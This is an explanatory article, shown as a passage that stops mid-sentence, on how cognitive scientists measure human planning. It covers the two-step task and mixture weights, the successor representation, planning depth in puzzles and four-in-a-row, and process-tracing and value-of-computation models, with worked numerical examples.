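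The 70/30 odds never change, but each of the four symbols on the coloured screens has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning which symbols are worth choosing. Daw and colleagues told participants that each first symbol led mainly to one colour, without saying which, and gave them 50 practice trials with different symbols.

Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. A player driven by habit becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a win. A player who looks ahead becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to the blue screen, where she just won.

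| Previous trial | Effect on a habit-driven player | Effect on a player who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, win | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

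Researchers call the habit-driven strategy model-free and the look-ahead strategy model-based. The "model" is the player's picture of how the task works, including which symbol usually leads to which colour. A model-free player uses only cached values, so they don't need this picture.

### The calculation for one trial

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out the equations for both strategies. A player who relies on cached values updates them with this rule:

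new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate, α, controls how much one result changes the stored value. Suppose every symbol's value starts at 0.5, α is 0.5, and a win counts as 1. After the win on the blue screen, the value of the symbol she chose there rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

The win also raises the value of A, but by less, because A came earlier. A second number, λ, sets how much of the credit reaches A. If λ is 0.6, A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65 while B stays at 0.5, so the habit-driven player now prefers A. (The full rule also moves A towards the stored value of the symbol that followed it. Both started at 0.5 here, so this step changes nothing.)

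The player who looks ahead learns the values of the symbols on the coloured screens in the same way, but calculates the values of A and B afresh:

value of A = P(pink | A) × best pink value + P(blue | A) × best blue value

P(pink | A) is the probability of reaching the pink screen after choosing A. The best pink value is still 0.5 and the best blue value is now 0.75, so A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so this player prefers B.

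Real players may do some of both, so researchers combine the two values using a mixture weight, w:

net value = w × look-ahead value + (1 − w) × cached value

A player with w = 0 uses only cached values, and a player with w = 1 uses only look-ahead. The researchers also assume that people choose the better option more often, but not always. With two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (net value of A − net value of B)))

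where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, our example gives:

| Mixture weight w | Net value of A | Net value of B | Chance of choosing A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.675 | 38% |

The researchers can learn very little about w from one choice, because even a player who only looks ahead would choose A 38% of the time. They need a long series of trials, and they look for the values of w, α, λ and β that make the whole series of choices most probable.

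### What people did

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each. On average, people were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as habit predicts, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as look-ahead predicts. The median mixture weight was 0.39, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. A second way of fitting the same choices gave a mean of 0.51, so the estimate depends partly on the statistical method.

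A model that combined the two strategies fitted the choices better than a model of either one alone. But people differed a lot. Only 10 of the 17 participants individually showed a clear sign of look-ahead, and 7 of those 10 also showed a clear sign of habit.

The calculation behind a weight of 0.39 assumes that a person blends the two values in the same proportion on every trial, so the weight doesn't mean that she looked ahead on 39% of trials. But someone who looked ahead on some trials and followed habit on the rest could end up with a similar weight.

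A low weight also doesn't show that someone can't look ahead, because doing so barely increases winnings in this task. Kool and colleagues simulated players with different mixture weights and found that players who looked ahead more didn't win more often, whatever their learning rate or consistency. For example, if the best pink symbol wins 60% of the time and the best blue one 50%, choosing A gives a 57% chance of winning and choosing B gives 53%. When the researchers designed a version in which looking ahead increased rewards, people relied on it more.

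### When people are busy or stressed

If the look-ahead pattern comes from effortful thinking, it should weaken when people have something else to think about. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people do a demanding second task with numbers during some trials. On those trials, their choices looked more like habit. The balance between look-ahead and habit shifted from trial to trial with the demands on their attention, which suggests that a single mixture weight for a whole session leaves out a good deal of variation.

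Practice can remove this effect. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found in two studies that a second task no longer reduced the look-ahead pattern in people who had trained on the two-step task. They concluded that people can learn to look ahead while doing something else. Practice may instead have given these people a shortcut that produces the same choices without look-ahead.

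Stress can also shift people towards habit. In *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) found that this shift was smaller in people with more working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Trait impulsivity and acute stress interact to influence choice and decision speed* describes the loss of look-ahead under stress as an established finding, and habit as seemingly unaffected.

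*Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* reports a study of 52 people who played a related two-stage game, half of them after a stressful procedure that involved immersing a hand. The stressed group earned less and chose the better first option less often, but stress strengthened habit-like learning only after bad outcomes. Stress may therefore change how people react to losing, as well as how much they look ahead.

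### Choices that look far-sighted without look-ahead

In the table of wins and transitions, habit is a simple tendency to repeat whatever came before a win. But habits can be more complicated, and Kuperwajs and colleagues note that some researchers think more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the apparent signs of look-ahead.

For example, a player could follow the rule "if I last won on blue, choose B; if I last won on pink, choose A". If she chooses A, gets a rare transition to blue and wins, she switches to B, as a player who looks ahead would tend to do. But she only has to remember the colour and apply the rule, without considering what will happen after she chooses B.

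She could in principle learn this rule by trial and error if she kept separate cached values for trials that follow a blue win and trials that follow a pink win, but it would be slow. Suppose that after a blue win, the symbol she picks on the blue screen wins 60% of the time and the one she picks on the pink screen wins 50%. B then wins 57% of the time and A wins 53%. In 201 trials, only about 50 would follow a blue win. If she tried each first symbol 25 times on those trials, luck would typically shift the difference between them by about 14 percentage points, far more than the 4 points she is trying to detect. Trial and error is therefore a more plausible explanation for players with very long training than for Daw's participants.

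People can find the rule much faster by thinking. A participant might realise during practice that she should go back to the colour that gave a reward, and then simply follow that rule. Like the runner with an if-then plan, she doesn't need to look ahead again on trial 150. Daw and colleagues raise a similar possibility: the brain could store a planner's recommendations and carry them out later without more planning. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, also point to evidence that the two systems are more intertwined than simple competition would suggest.

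People can also look ahead at different times. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite studies in which people seemed to simulate steps when they received a reward or while resting between trials. A player could update her preference for B as soon as she wins on blue, and have nothing left to work out when the next trial begins.

The results with a second task show that the look-ahead pattern depends on mental resources that a number task also uses. They don't show whether players are simulating anything, because a player who follows the colour rule has to remember the colour of her last win, and a number task could make her forget it. Her choices would then look less far-sighted even though she had never been simulating.

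### Look-ahead that resembles habit

Look-ahead can also be mistaken for habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an argument that some people whose choices look habitual are looking ahead but misunderstand the task.

Suppose our player chooses A, lands on blue and wins, but wrongly believes that A usually leads to blue. She looks ahead with the 70% and 30% reversed, so A seems worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 and B seems worth 0.575. She chooses A again, and a researcher who assumes she knows the correct odds counts the choice as evidence of habit. If she makes this error often, her estimated mixture weight will be low even though she looks ahead on every trial.

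This could easily happen in an experiment with meaningless symbols and instructions that don't reveal which symbol leads to which colour. Wise, Emery and Radulescu (2024), in *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, describe a study in which people made more model-based choices when the instructions told a story than when they described the task in abstract terms. They suggest that familiar objects and actions encourage people to use what they know about the task. The story may also have corrected misunderstandings, in which case some of the choices that looked habitual under the abstract instructions came from misunderstanding the task.

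Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, tested a version of this explanation with 192 people. Compulsive people tend to show less of the look-ahead pattern, and the researchers wanted to know whether this is because they have a poorer mental model of the task or because they have trouble using it when they choose. Among other things, the researchers measured how much people slowed down after an unexpected event, since a player who doesn't know which transitions are rare has no reason to be surprised by one. The study linked the deficit to a faulty mental model. If that is right, a low mixture weight can reflect what someone has learned about the task as well as how they choose.

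*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* examines how changing the task's structure affects when each strategy would lead someone to repeat a choice. So researchers who modify the task can't assume that the original pattern of wins and transitions still separates habit from look-ahead.

### A stored summary of what comes next

The successor representation is another way to make far-sighted choices without simulating the future. The player stores how often choosing A has led to each later situation and, separately, how good each of those situations is now, rather than a single value for A.

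Suppose she has usually picked one favourite symbol on each screen, "pink 1" or "blue 1", nine times out of ten. Since A leads to pink 70% of the time, 63% of her choices of A have ended with pink 1 (0.7 × 0.9). Her full summary looks like this:

| | Pink 1 | Pink 2 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often A led here | 63% | 7% | 27% | 3% |
| How often B led here | 27% | 3% | 63% | 7% |
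| Current chance of winning | 60% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

To value A, she multiplies each number in the first row by the chance of winning below it and adds the results: 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.54. The same calculation for B gives 0.51.

Suppose she learns that one of the blue symbols has improved and now pays 70% of the time. Her response depends on which symbol it is.

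| What she learns | Successor representation | One-step look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | A 0.54, B 0.51: choose A | A 0.57, B 0.53: choose A |
| Blue 1 now pays 70% | A 0.60, B 0.63: choose B | A 0.63, B 0.67: choose B |
| Blue 2 now pays 70% | A 0.56, B 0.54: choose A | A 0.63, B 0.67: choose B |

If her usual blue symbol improves, both methods favour B immediately. If the blue symbol she rarely picks improves instead, the player who looks ahead realises that she would pick it next time and switches to B. The player with the stored summary gives the improvement little weight, because she has rarely picked that symbol. She would need some new experience on the blue screen before her summary reflected the change.

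The usual analysis of the two-step task compares people's choices after wins and losses that follow common and rare transitions. A player with a successor representation can switch to B after a rare transition and a win, so the analysis may count her as looking ahead. To distinguish her from a player who does look ahead, an experimenter has to change something that makes the successor representation wrong, such as which symbol on a screen is better or which colour A leads to.

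Behaviour that suits later outcomes therefore doesn't by itself show that someone simulated them. The same ambiguity arises when researchers test artificial networks. In people, brain recordings can help by showing whether they represent later steps while they are choosing. The mixture weight also can't measure how far ahead someone can plan, because each trial ends after two choices.

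## How many steps ahead people plan in puzzles and games

Researchers estimate planning depth by fitting search programs to people's choices in longer tasks. If a program that searches three steps ahead predicts a player's moves better than programs that search one step or five, her estimated planning depth is three. That is the search depth of the program that best predicts her moves, but she may have chosen them in another way.

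### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, ran the pruning experiment mentioned at the start, in which people had to accept large losses to reach later gains. Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen, each with two buttons that led to two other boxes. Each move had a fixed payoff: a gain of 140 pence, a gain or loss of 20 pence, or a large loss, set at 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the group. Participants first practised until they could find their way between the boxes. They then had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

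The researchers compared programs that valued each move like this:

value of a move = its payoff + (1 − chance of stopping) × value of the best next move

A program that never stopped early predicted 77% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The fit improved when the program had some chance of stopping after every move, and improved again when it also had a separate chance of stopping after a large loss.

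Suppose a player has two moves left. She can lose 70 and then gain 140, or lose 20 and then gain 20. With made-up chances of stopping, the programs value the two routes as follows:

| Route | Never stops | Stops 20% of the time | Stops 20% of the time, but 60% after a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70, then +140 | 70 | 42 | −14 |
| −20, then +20 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Only the last program prefers the second route, which earns 70 pence less.

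Of the 46 participants, 40 were estimated to be more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. In the group with losses of 140, this pruning cost them nothing because an equally good route always avoided the large loss. In the other two groups it cost them money, yet they seemed just as likely to prune. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex that people don't adjust to suit the task.

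Dislike of losses does not seem to fully explain why people avoid these routes. Participants weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but pruning still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for this. People may also have seen the later gain and given it little weight, which is harder to rule out. The equation multiplies everything after a loss by a number below one, so it fits people who stop thinking at the loss as well as those who continue but care less about what follows.

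People pruned at some large losses but not all. They often took a loss that was worth taking when only three moves remained, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

Past rewards also led people to choose moves that look-ahead should have ruled out. Moving to one box cost 20 pence but often led to the 140-pence gain. With only one move left, people still moved there about 40% of the time instead of taking a 20-pence gain, although they would then have no move left to collect the 140 pence. They seem to have relied on a cached value for that move, even though they were otherwise looking ahead.

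### Puzzles that need different depths

Eluchans and colleagues asked whether people look further ahead when a problem requires it. Their participants solved up to 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle showed a grid of points joined by lines, with gems on some points. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the gems without visiting any point twice. They could backtrack, but they earned a higher score for finishing sooner.

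One step of planning depth here means one gem, which may be several moves away. In some puzzles, a player can collect every gem by always heading for the nearest one. In others, the nearest gem is in a dead end that she can't leave without crossing points she has already used, so she needs to see that she must collect it last.

The researchers wrote a planner that finds the shortest path to the next n gems, follows it and then plans again. They ran it with each n from 1 to 8. A puzzle's required depth was the smallest n with which the planner could solve it. They then compared the number of gems people collected before first backing up with the number each version of the planner collected.

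Among the 65 people who tried at least 80 puzzles, first attempts usually looked most like those of the planner whose depth matched what the puzzle required. This was true at every required depth from one to eight. People never saw the same puzzle twice, so they couldn't have learned stored values for it.

But people's choices varied more than the planners' did. Adding random moves to the planners improved the fit, and more randomness was needed for the deeper puzzles. With random moves added, a planner that always looked eight gems ahead fit people's choices about as well as one that adjusted its depth. No puzzle had more than eight gems, so people may have tried to plan the whole route every time and made more mistakes on the harder puzzles.

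If people do adjust how many steps ahead they plan, it isn't clear how. They can't know how many steps they need before they have done some planning. They might judge the difficulty from a quick look at the map, or start with a short plan and extend it until it seems good enough.

People may also differ in how far ahead they plan. Hey and Knoll (2007), in *How far ahead do people plan?*, inferred planning depth from choices in a series of risky decisions. Just over half of the participants planned fully, and the rest didn't plan ahead at all. If full planning took four steps, the average depth would be about two and a half, a depth nobody used. Eluchans and colleagues matched their planners to the whole group's choices on each puzzle, so they could have missed a similar split among their participants.

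### A search program for four-in-a-row

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search completely. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test whether better players look further ahead, a question the chess transcripts had left in dispute.

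Their program scores a position with a formula called an evaluation function. The function counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a line that could still become four. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds points for pieces near the centre, and subtracts points for the opponent's patterns.

The program then uses best-first search, which means that it always explores the most promising line next. An example from the study starts with Black to move:

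1. The program tries two moves for Black and evaluates the resulting positions. Move A scores 2.3 and move B scores 1.8.
2. Since A looks better, the program tries three replies by White. The resulting positions score 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 for Black. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so A is now worth only 0.3.

B now looks better at 1.8, so the program explores B next. A greedy player would have chosen A.

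The program also prunes moves that score too far below the best one. Suppose the cutoff is one point, and a third move, C, scores 1.1 at the start. C is 1.2 points behind A, so the program prunes it. When A falls to 0.3, C would be second-best, but the program has already pruned it.

To imitate human mistakes, the program adds random errors to its evaluations and overlooks some of the patterns on the board. Its planning depth is the length of the line it rates best for both players when it stops searching. After the two expansions above, the depth would be one, because the program now rates B highest and hasn't searched past it, even though it has searched two steps along A.

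The researchers fitted the program to each of 40 people who played against one another, then used it to predict moves left out of the fitting. It predicted 41% of them correctly. They also tried 22 alternative versions and found that the program needed the pattern-based evaluation, the search and the overlooked patterns to predict people's choices well.

The program also predicted behaviour other than moves fairly well. Its predictions of how long people would take over each move correlated with the actual times at 0.35 on average. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the program considered correlated at 0.54 with the squares people looked at. A program that only imitated people's final choices would not be expected to predict either of these.

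### What changes with practice

Thirty people played four-in-a-row against a computer over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a step per session, or about one step from the first session to the last. They also overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights people gave to different patterns didn't improve.

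Planning depth also grew with experience among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Their evaluations improved too, perhaps because they were worse to begin with.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated planning depth was greater when they had more time, as expected if the estimate reflects how much they searched. But they didn't play better, and with 20 seconds they overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled out the benefit of searching further.

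The 2026 review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes a faster task in which time pressure also affected planning. People traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger ones. Their choices were consistent with planning several steps ahead. Under time pressure, they tended to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, rather than calculate less precisely.

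The program best matched individual four-in-a-row players when it searched four to six moves ahead. This is more than the players reported and more than some earlier studies found. van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people don't necessarily plan all of these moves in equal detail. The program's random errors add up along a line of moves, so its plans become vaguer as they get longer. It also stops searching at a random point, often long after it has settled on a move.

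When people try out moves on a board instead of in their heads, we can see how much they search. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, 2022) gave 915 people positions from similar games in which one player could force a win within three to five moves. Participants could try moves for both sides before answering. They tried 21 to 40 moves on average, depending on the position, while a standard search algorithm had to examine 49 to 97,098 moves to find the solution.

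The four-in-a-row program, by comparison, expanded an average of 636 positions per move when fitted to people's choices. People in Amir's study may have done some of their searching mentally, and they may have hurried because the tasks were paid online work. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the program's count as the number of positions people imagine. Participants in that study also concentrated on lines running through their own last move. This saved effort, but a narrower focus was associated with missing more of the opponent's winning moves.

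### The same move can suggest different depths

A program's estimated depth depends on its evaluation function. Suppose Black has two adjacent pieces in a row, with empty squares on both sides, and adds a third next to them. White can block only one end, so unless White can win at once, Black completes the line at the other end.

One player might find this move by looking three steps ahead: her third piece, White's block and her winning piece. Another might already know that three in a line with both ends open usually wins, so she only has to look one step ahead and recognise the pattern.

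If the evaluation function gives this pattern a high value, the program can find the move by searching one step ahead. If the function leaves the pattern out, the program has to search three steps ahead, and a researcher would estimate that both players looked three steps ahead.

Learning patterns through practice could look like deeper planning. If a player learns patterns that the program lacks, she may search less while the program needs more search to match her moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues considered this problem and found that they could use the program to distinguish deeper search from changes in the weights of patterns it already included. Stronger players also still had greater depth in alternative versions of the program. But the researchers couldn't rule out an effect from patterns missing from every version.

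The time-limit experiment gives some independent support. The limit varied at random from game to game, so players with 20 seconds hadn't learned more patterns than players with 5. A difference in depth between those games therefore more likely reflects a difference in search. The experiment doesn't show whether the true depth is five or two.

### What the search program missed

A program that predicts 41% of players' moves may be missing something, or people may be too unpredictable for any program to do much better. It is hard to tell which from its errors, because most positions after the opening occur only once, even in millions of games. When a player makes an odd move in such a position, there are no other players' moves to help show whether she had a reason or slipped.

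Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, got around this by training neural networks to predict people's moves in 10.9 million four-in-a-row games from the phone app. Such a network can learn which moves people tend to make from many similar positions, without a theory of planning. They trained larger and larger networks until extra size stopped helping much, then used the best one to estimate how predictable people are.

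The best network predicted 41.7% of moves in games it hadn't seen, while the search program predicted 34.9%. The program did better in the laboratory study partly because the researchers fitted it to each person there, whereas here they used one set of values for everyone. They then looked at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most, and tested three changes to the program.

The simplest was a preference for opening in a corner, especially the top left, although this has no strategic value. Adding this preference to the program slightly improved its predictions.

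Fixing a problem with pruning brought a larger improvement. The program often failed to block an opponent who was about to win, a mistake people didn't regularly make. A blocking move might create no useful pattern for the player, so it could score lower than an attacking move elsewhere. The program then dropped it, like move C in the example, before looking far enough ahead to see that it was essential. After the researchers gave extra value to blocking immediate threats, the program found most of the blocking moves it had been missing.

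They also tested whether people value lines that look promising but have no room to become four. Adding these patterns corrected some errors but introduced others, and the overall predictions didn't improve.

The blocking change and the corner preference together closed only about a tenth of the gap between the program and the network, measured by how much probability each gave to the moves people made. The program therefore still lacks most of what makes these players predictable, and some of what is missing could affect the estimated depth. For example, people may notice a threat at a glance without simulating the opponent's next move. A program that can find the block only by searching would count that as look-ahead.

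### Playing a new game for the first time

People learning four-in-a-row could play it repeatedly even in their first session. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead studied people who had never played a given game. They created 121 board games by changing the board size, the number of pieces needed in a line, and other rules, such as whether completing a line meant winning or losing. In one experiment, 302 people played one another at 40 of these games plus tic-tac-toe, and no one played the same game more than once.

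The researchers compared a novice model with an expert model based on the four-in-a-row program. The novice model considers each possible move and scores it immediately:

score = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of line blocked) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

Closeness to the centre runs from 0 to 1. The model usually subtracts 0.5 from the length of a blocked line because people tend to favour attack over defence. Extending a line to three therefore adds 2³ = 8 to the score, while stopping the opponent from making a line of three adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The model chooses higher-scoring moves more often, but not every time.

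| | Novice model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | 1 | About 5 |
| What it evaluates | The move's effect on nearby lines, and its distance from the centre | Lines across the whole board |
| Search before a move | Scores each legal move once | Expands 636 positions |
| Games in which it best explained people's moves | 37 of 41 (including tic-tac-toe) | At most 4 of 41 |

On a typical move, the novice model assigned about 1.7 times as much probability as the expert model to the square the person chose. It also accounted for more than half of the choices made by 243 of the 302 players. It did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on games where completing a line meant losing. Deeper search became more competitive late in a game, when there were fewer moves to consider.

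A planning depth of one is greedy by the definition used here, but it can still produce sensible moves. The novice model blocks threats because its formula includes what the opponent would gain by taking the same square, which builds a small part of the next step into the evaluation function. A researcher who left that term out might need a depth of two to explain the same moves.

The novice and expert models differ in both evaluation and depth, so the comparison of moves doesn't show that depth alone made the difference. In another experiment, which tested depth more directly, Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge how likely each side was to win a game before anyone had played it. The novice model explained 81% of the variation between games in these judgements, and the expert model explained 65%. When the researchers made the novice model search deeper without changing its other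 features, it fitted people's judgements less well.

To make these judgements, the novice model simulates about six complete games, choosing each move by looking only one step ahead. If people do something similar, they may imagine a long sequence of moves without comparing many alternatives, and their planning depth at each move would still be one.

Experience may explain part of the difference between the first-time players' depth of one and the four-in-a-row players' depth of four to six. But estimated depth grew by only about one step over five sessions of four-in-a-row. Unless people start looking much further ahead within their first few games, practice can't explain the whole difference, and some of it probably comes from the programs used to measure depth.

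## What people inspect before choosing, and the cost of thinking further

Someone's moves reveal little about the thinking behind them. In one planning task with only eight possible routes, a person could consider the steps in more than 2.7 billion different orders before picking a route. Researchers can learn more about this thinking through process tracing. They hide information about later steps until the participant clicks on it or looks at it, and record what she inspects, in what order, and when she stops.

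Johnson and colleagues used this method in 2002 to study bargaining. Two people took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. Suppose they have $5 to split now and $2 in the next and final round. Whoever refuses the first offer proposes the split of the $2, so she can't expect more than $2 by refusing. A proposer who looks ahead can therefore offer slightly over $2 and keep the rest. This requires knowing how much money the later round holds, which the bargainers in the study often didn't check. A proposer who never uncovers the $2 can't have based her offer on it. Uncovering it is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have seen the number and ignored it.

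Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a newer approach that combines process tracing with a theory of when further thinking is worthwhile. In the first experiment of this kind, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web of circles, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They had three moves per round and tried to get the highest total. Before moving, they could click on circles to see their payoffs, but had to wait three seconds between clicks. They could click only on circles next to the spider or next to a circle they had already uncovered.

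### When another look is worth its cost

Suppose a player can go left for 6 points or right for an unknown payoff. She knows that the right is worth either 1 or 9, with equal chances, so it averages 5. If she doesn't look, she goes left and gets 6. If she looks, half the time she finds the 9 and takes it, and half the time she finds the 1 and goes left for 6. That averages 7.5, so looking is worth 1.5 points:

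worth of a look = average value of the best choice after looking − value of the best choice now

She should look if the time and effort cost her less than 1.5 points. The answer changes with the payoffs:

| Left | Right | Worth of looking right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 or 9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 or 5.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 or 9 | 0 |

In the last two rows she would learn something, but she would go left whatever she found.

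Checking the option she already prefers can also help. If the left is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9 and the right is always worth 5, she would go left without looking and get 6 on average. Looking first lets her switch to the right when the left is worth 3, which raises her average to 7.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) weighs the value of a look against what the person could have earned in the same time. If she usually earns 2 points a second and a look takes half a second, she gives up 1 point to take it, so a look worth 1.5 points is worth taking. If she usually earns 4 points a second, she gives up 2 points for the same look, and she should stop thinking and act.

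Valuing looks one at a time can make a person stop too early. Suppose the left is worth 6.5 and the right has two hidden payoffs, each equally likely to be 0 or 4. A single look can't change her choice, because even if she finds a 4, the right still averages only 6. But if she looks twice, she has a one-in-four chance of finding two 4s, which would make the right worth 8. The spider-task study therefore calculated the best complete strategy for clicking and stopping, given a fixed cost per click. It also tested a model that valued each click as if it were the last, which generally earned less and predicted people's clicks less well.

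### What people chose to uncover

People in the spider task clicked efficiently. They earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 points less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks. About 82% of their clicks continued a route that looked at least as good as any other at that moment, compared with 52% for random clicking. Continuing the best-looking route is best-first search, the same method as in the four-in-a-row program, and in this task it is close to the best strategy.

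They were less efficient at deciding when to stop. The best strategy depends mainly on how far the leading route is ahead of the next one, since further clicks probably won't change the choice when the lead is large. People responded to the size of the lead, but much less strongly than the model did.

Best-first search also predicted many people's clicks well. It was the best model for 41 of the 95 people, while the cost-benefit model was best for 45. To tell the two models apart, the researchers needed tasks in which best-first search is a poor strategy.

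In a second experiment, 298 people chose between four paths of five steps each. When the large gains and losses were all on the first step of each path, people tended to compare the first steps of different paths. Another group, for whom the large gains and losses were on the last step, tended to click all the way down one path before trying another, ignoring small losses on the way. How far ahead people inspect therefore depends on where they expect to find something important. But these participants knew where the large gains and losses could be and had practised with immediate feedback, two advantages that people often lack outside the laboratory.

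A third experiment let 291 people click on any circle at any time, so they could plan backward. When the payoffs on the last step were nine times as large as those on the first, people most often began by clicking on a last step. When payoffs were equally large everywhere, they strongly preferred to work forward. In that condition, 92% of their clicks were on circles that came right after one they had already uncovered, compared with 76% for the cost-benefit model. This preference reduced their earnings very little, since working strictly forward earns nearly as much when payoffs are equally large everywhere.

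The researchers also had 93 people plan road trips by typing in city names to see their hotel prices. Only 7% of searches skipped ahead to a city before the person had checked one leading to it. People did this more often when it was more useful, so they can start from the end but seem to need a good reason to.

In seven of the eight conditions in these experiments, the cost-benefit model predicted clicks better than combinations of simpler rules did. On the road trips, it did so only after the researchers added a preference for working forward. A good fit doesn't mean people calculate the best strategy. In the first spider task, a strategy has to cover more than four billion possible patterns of revealed payoffs, so people must be using some shortcut, which nobody has yet identified.

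### Does clicking change how people plan?

Planning with a mouse, as people do in these experiments, may differ from planning in one's head. Once a person uncovers a payoff, it stays on the screen, so she doesn't have to remember it. The three-second wait may also make her think harder about each step than she usually would. And she clicks to find out something she doesn't know, whereas a chess player thinking ahead can already see the whole position.

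The researchers reply that people's clicks resemble their behaviour in tasks without clicking, where they also seem to follow the most promising line and abandon routes after a large loss. This is probably their best argument, although the evidence from those tasks is itself indirect. They also argue that people's preference for working forward came from ordinary planning, since nothing in the third experiment required it. That is plausible, but people may just read a diagram outward from where the spider sits.

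Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss a theory that treats planning as a search for information inside one's own head. A chess player knows where every piece stands, but she has to spend time thinking to find out what follows from a bishop sacrifice. The theory of when to look for information applies both to this kind of thinking and to inspecting the outside world, so the difference between them may matter less than it seems.

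The missing memory load is harder to dismiss. The researchers present it partly as an advantage, because it shows what people do when memory isn't a constraint and so gives other experiments a baseline. But a person who can click through twelve circles in a sensible order may lose track after four when she has to hold them in mind. Kuperwajs and colleagues list the best way to search with limited memory as an open question, since most of these theories assume a fixed penalty for each step of thinking and a person who forgets nothing.

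Process tracing is therefore better evidence about what people consider worth inspecting than about how many steps they can plan unaided.

### Simulating a few steps and estimating the rest

In the first spider task, a hidden circle was worth zero on average, so experience couldn't tell a player anything more about it. Usually a person has some idea of how good a situation is before she thinks it through. The plan-until-habit scheme makes use of this by adding a cached value to the rewards for the first d steps, which she simulates:

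value of a route = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(d−1)r_d + γ^d V

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. V is the cached value at the frontier, the point where the simulation stops. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose she simulates two steps, the first of which would lose her 2 points and the second earn her 3. Her cached value for the situation after that is 10, and γ is 0.9. The route is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.8.

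If the cached value is off by 4 points, her estimate for the whole route is off by 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. If she simulates a third step and the next cached value is also off by 4, the error shrinks to 0.729 × 4 = 2.92. In this example the extra step reduces the error by only about a third of a point, so it is worth taking only if it takes very little effort or if two routes are close in value. Deeper search can help more in chess, where a position often becomes easier to judge as the game goes on.

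Sezener and colleagues use this scheme to explain why practice can turn planning into habit. As cached values become more reliable, the agent has less need to simulate. In their computer simulation of a 7 × 7 grid, an agent without experience searched almost evenly in all directions, while an agent with some experience searched mostly towards the goal. The scheme also predicts shallower planning under time pressure, which fits an earlier experiment they cite.

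But estimated search depth in four-in-a-row increased with practice. This is also consistent with the theory, because practice might speed up each step of simulation as well as improve the cached values. To predict whether a person will search more or less as she improves, a researcher would have to measure each effect separately, which is hard to do from choices alone.

### How long chess players think

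Online chess sites record how long players take over each move, so researchers can test the cost-benefit account without asking anyone to click on hidden payoffs. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from the site Lichess. They used Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than grandmasters, to estimate how much a player would gain from calculating in each position:

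benefit of calculating = chance of winning after the best move from a deep search − chance of winning after the move that a one-step search would choose

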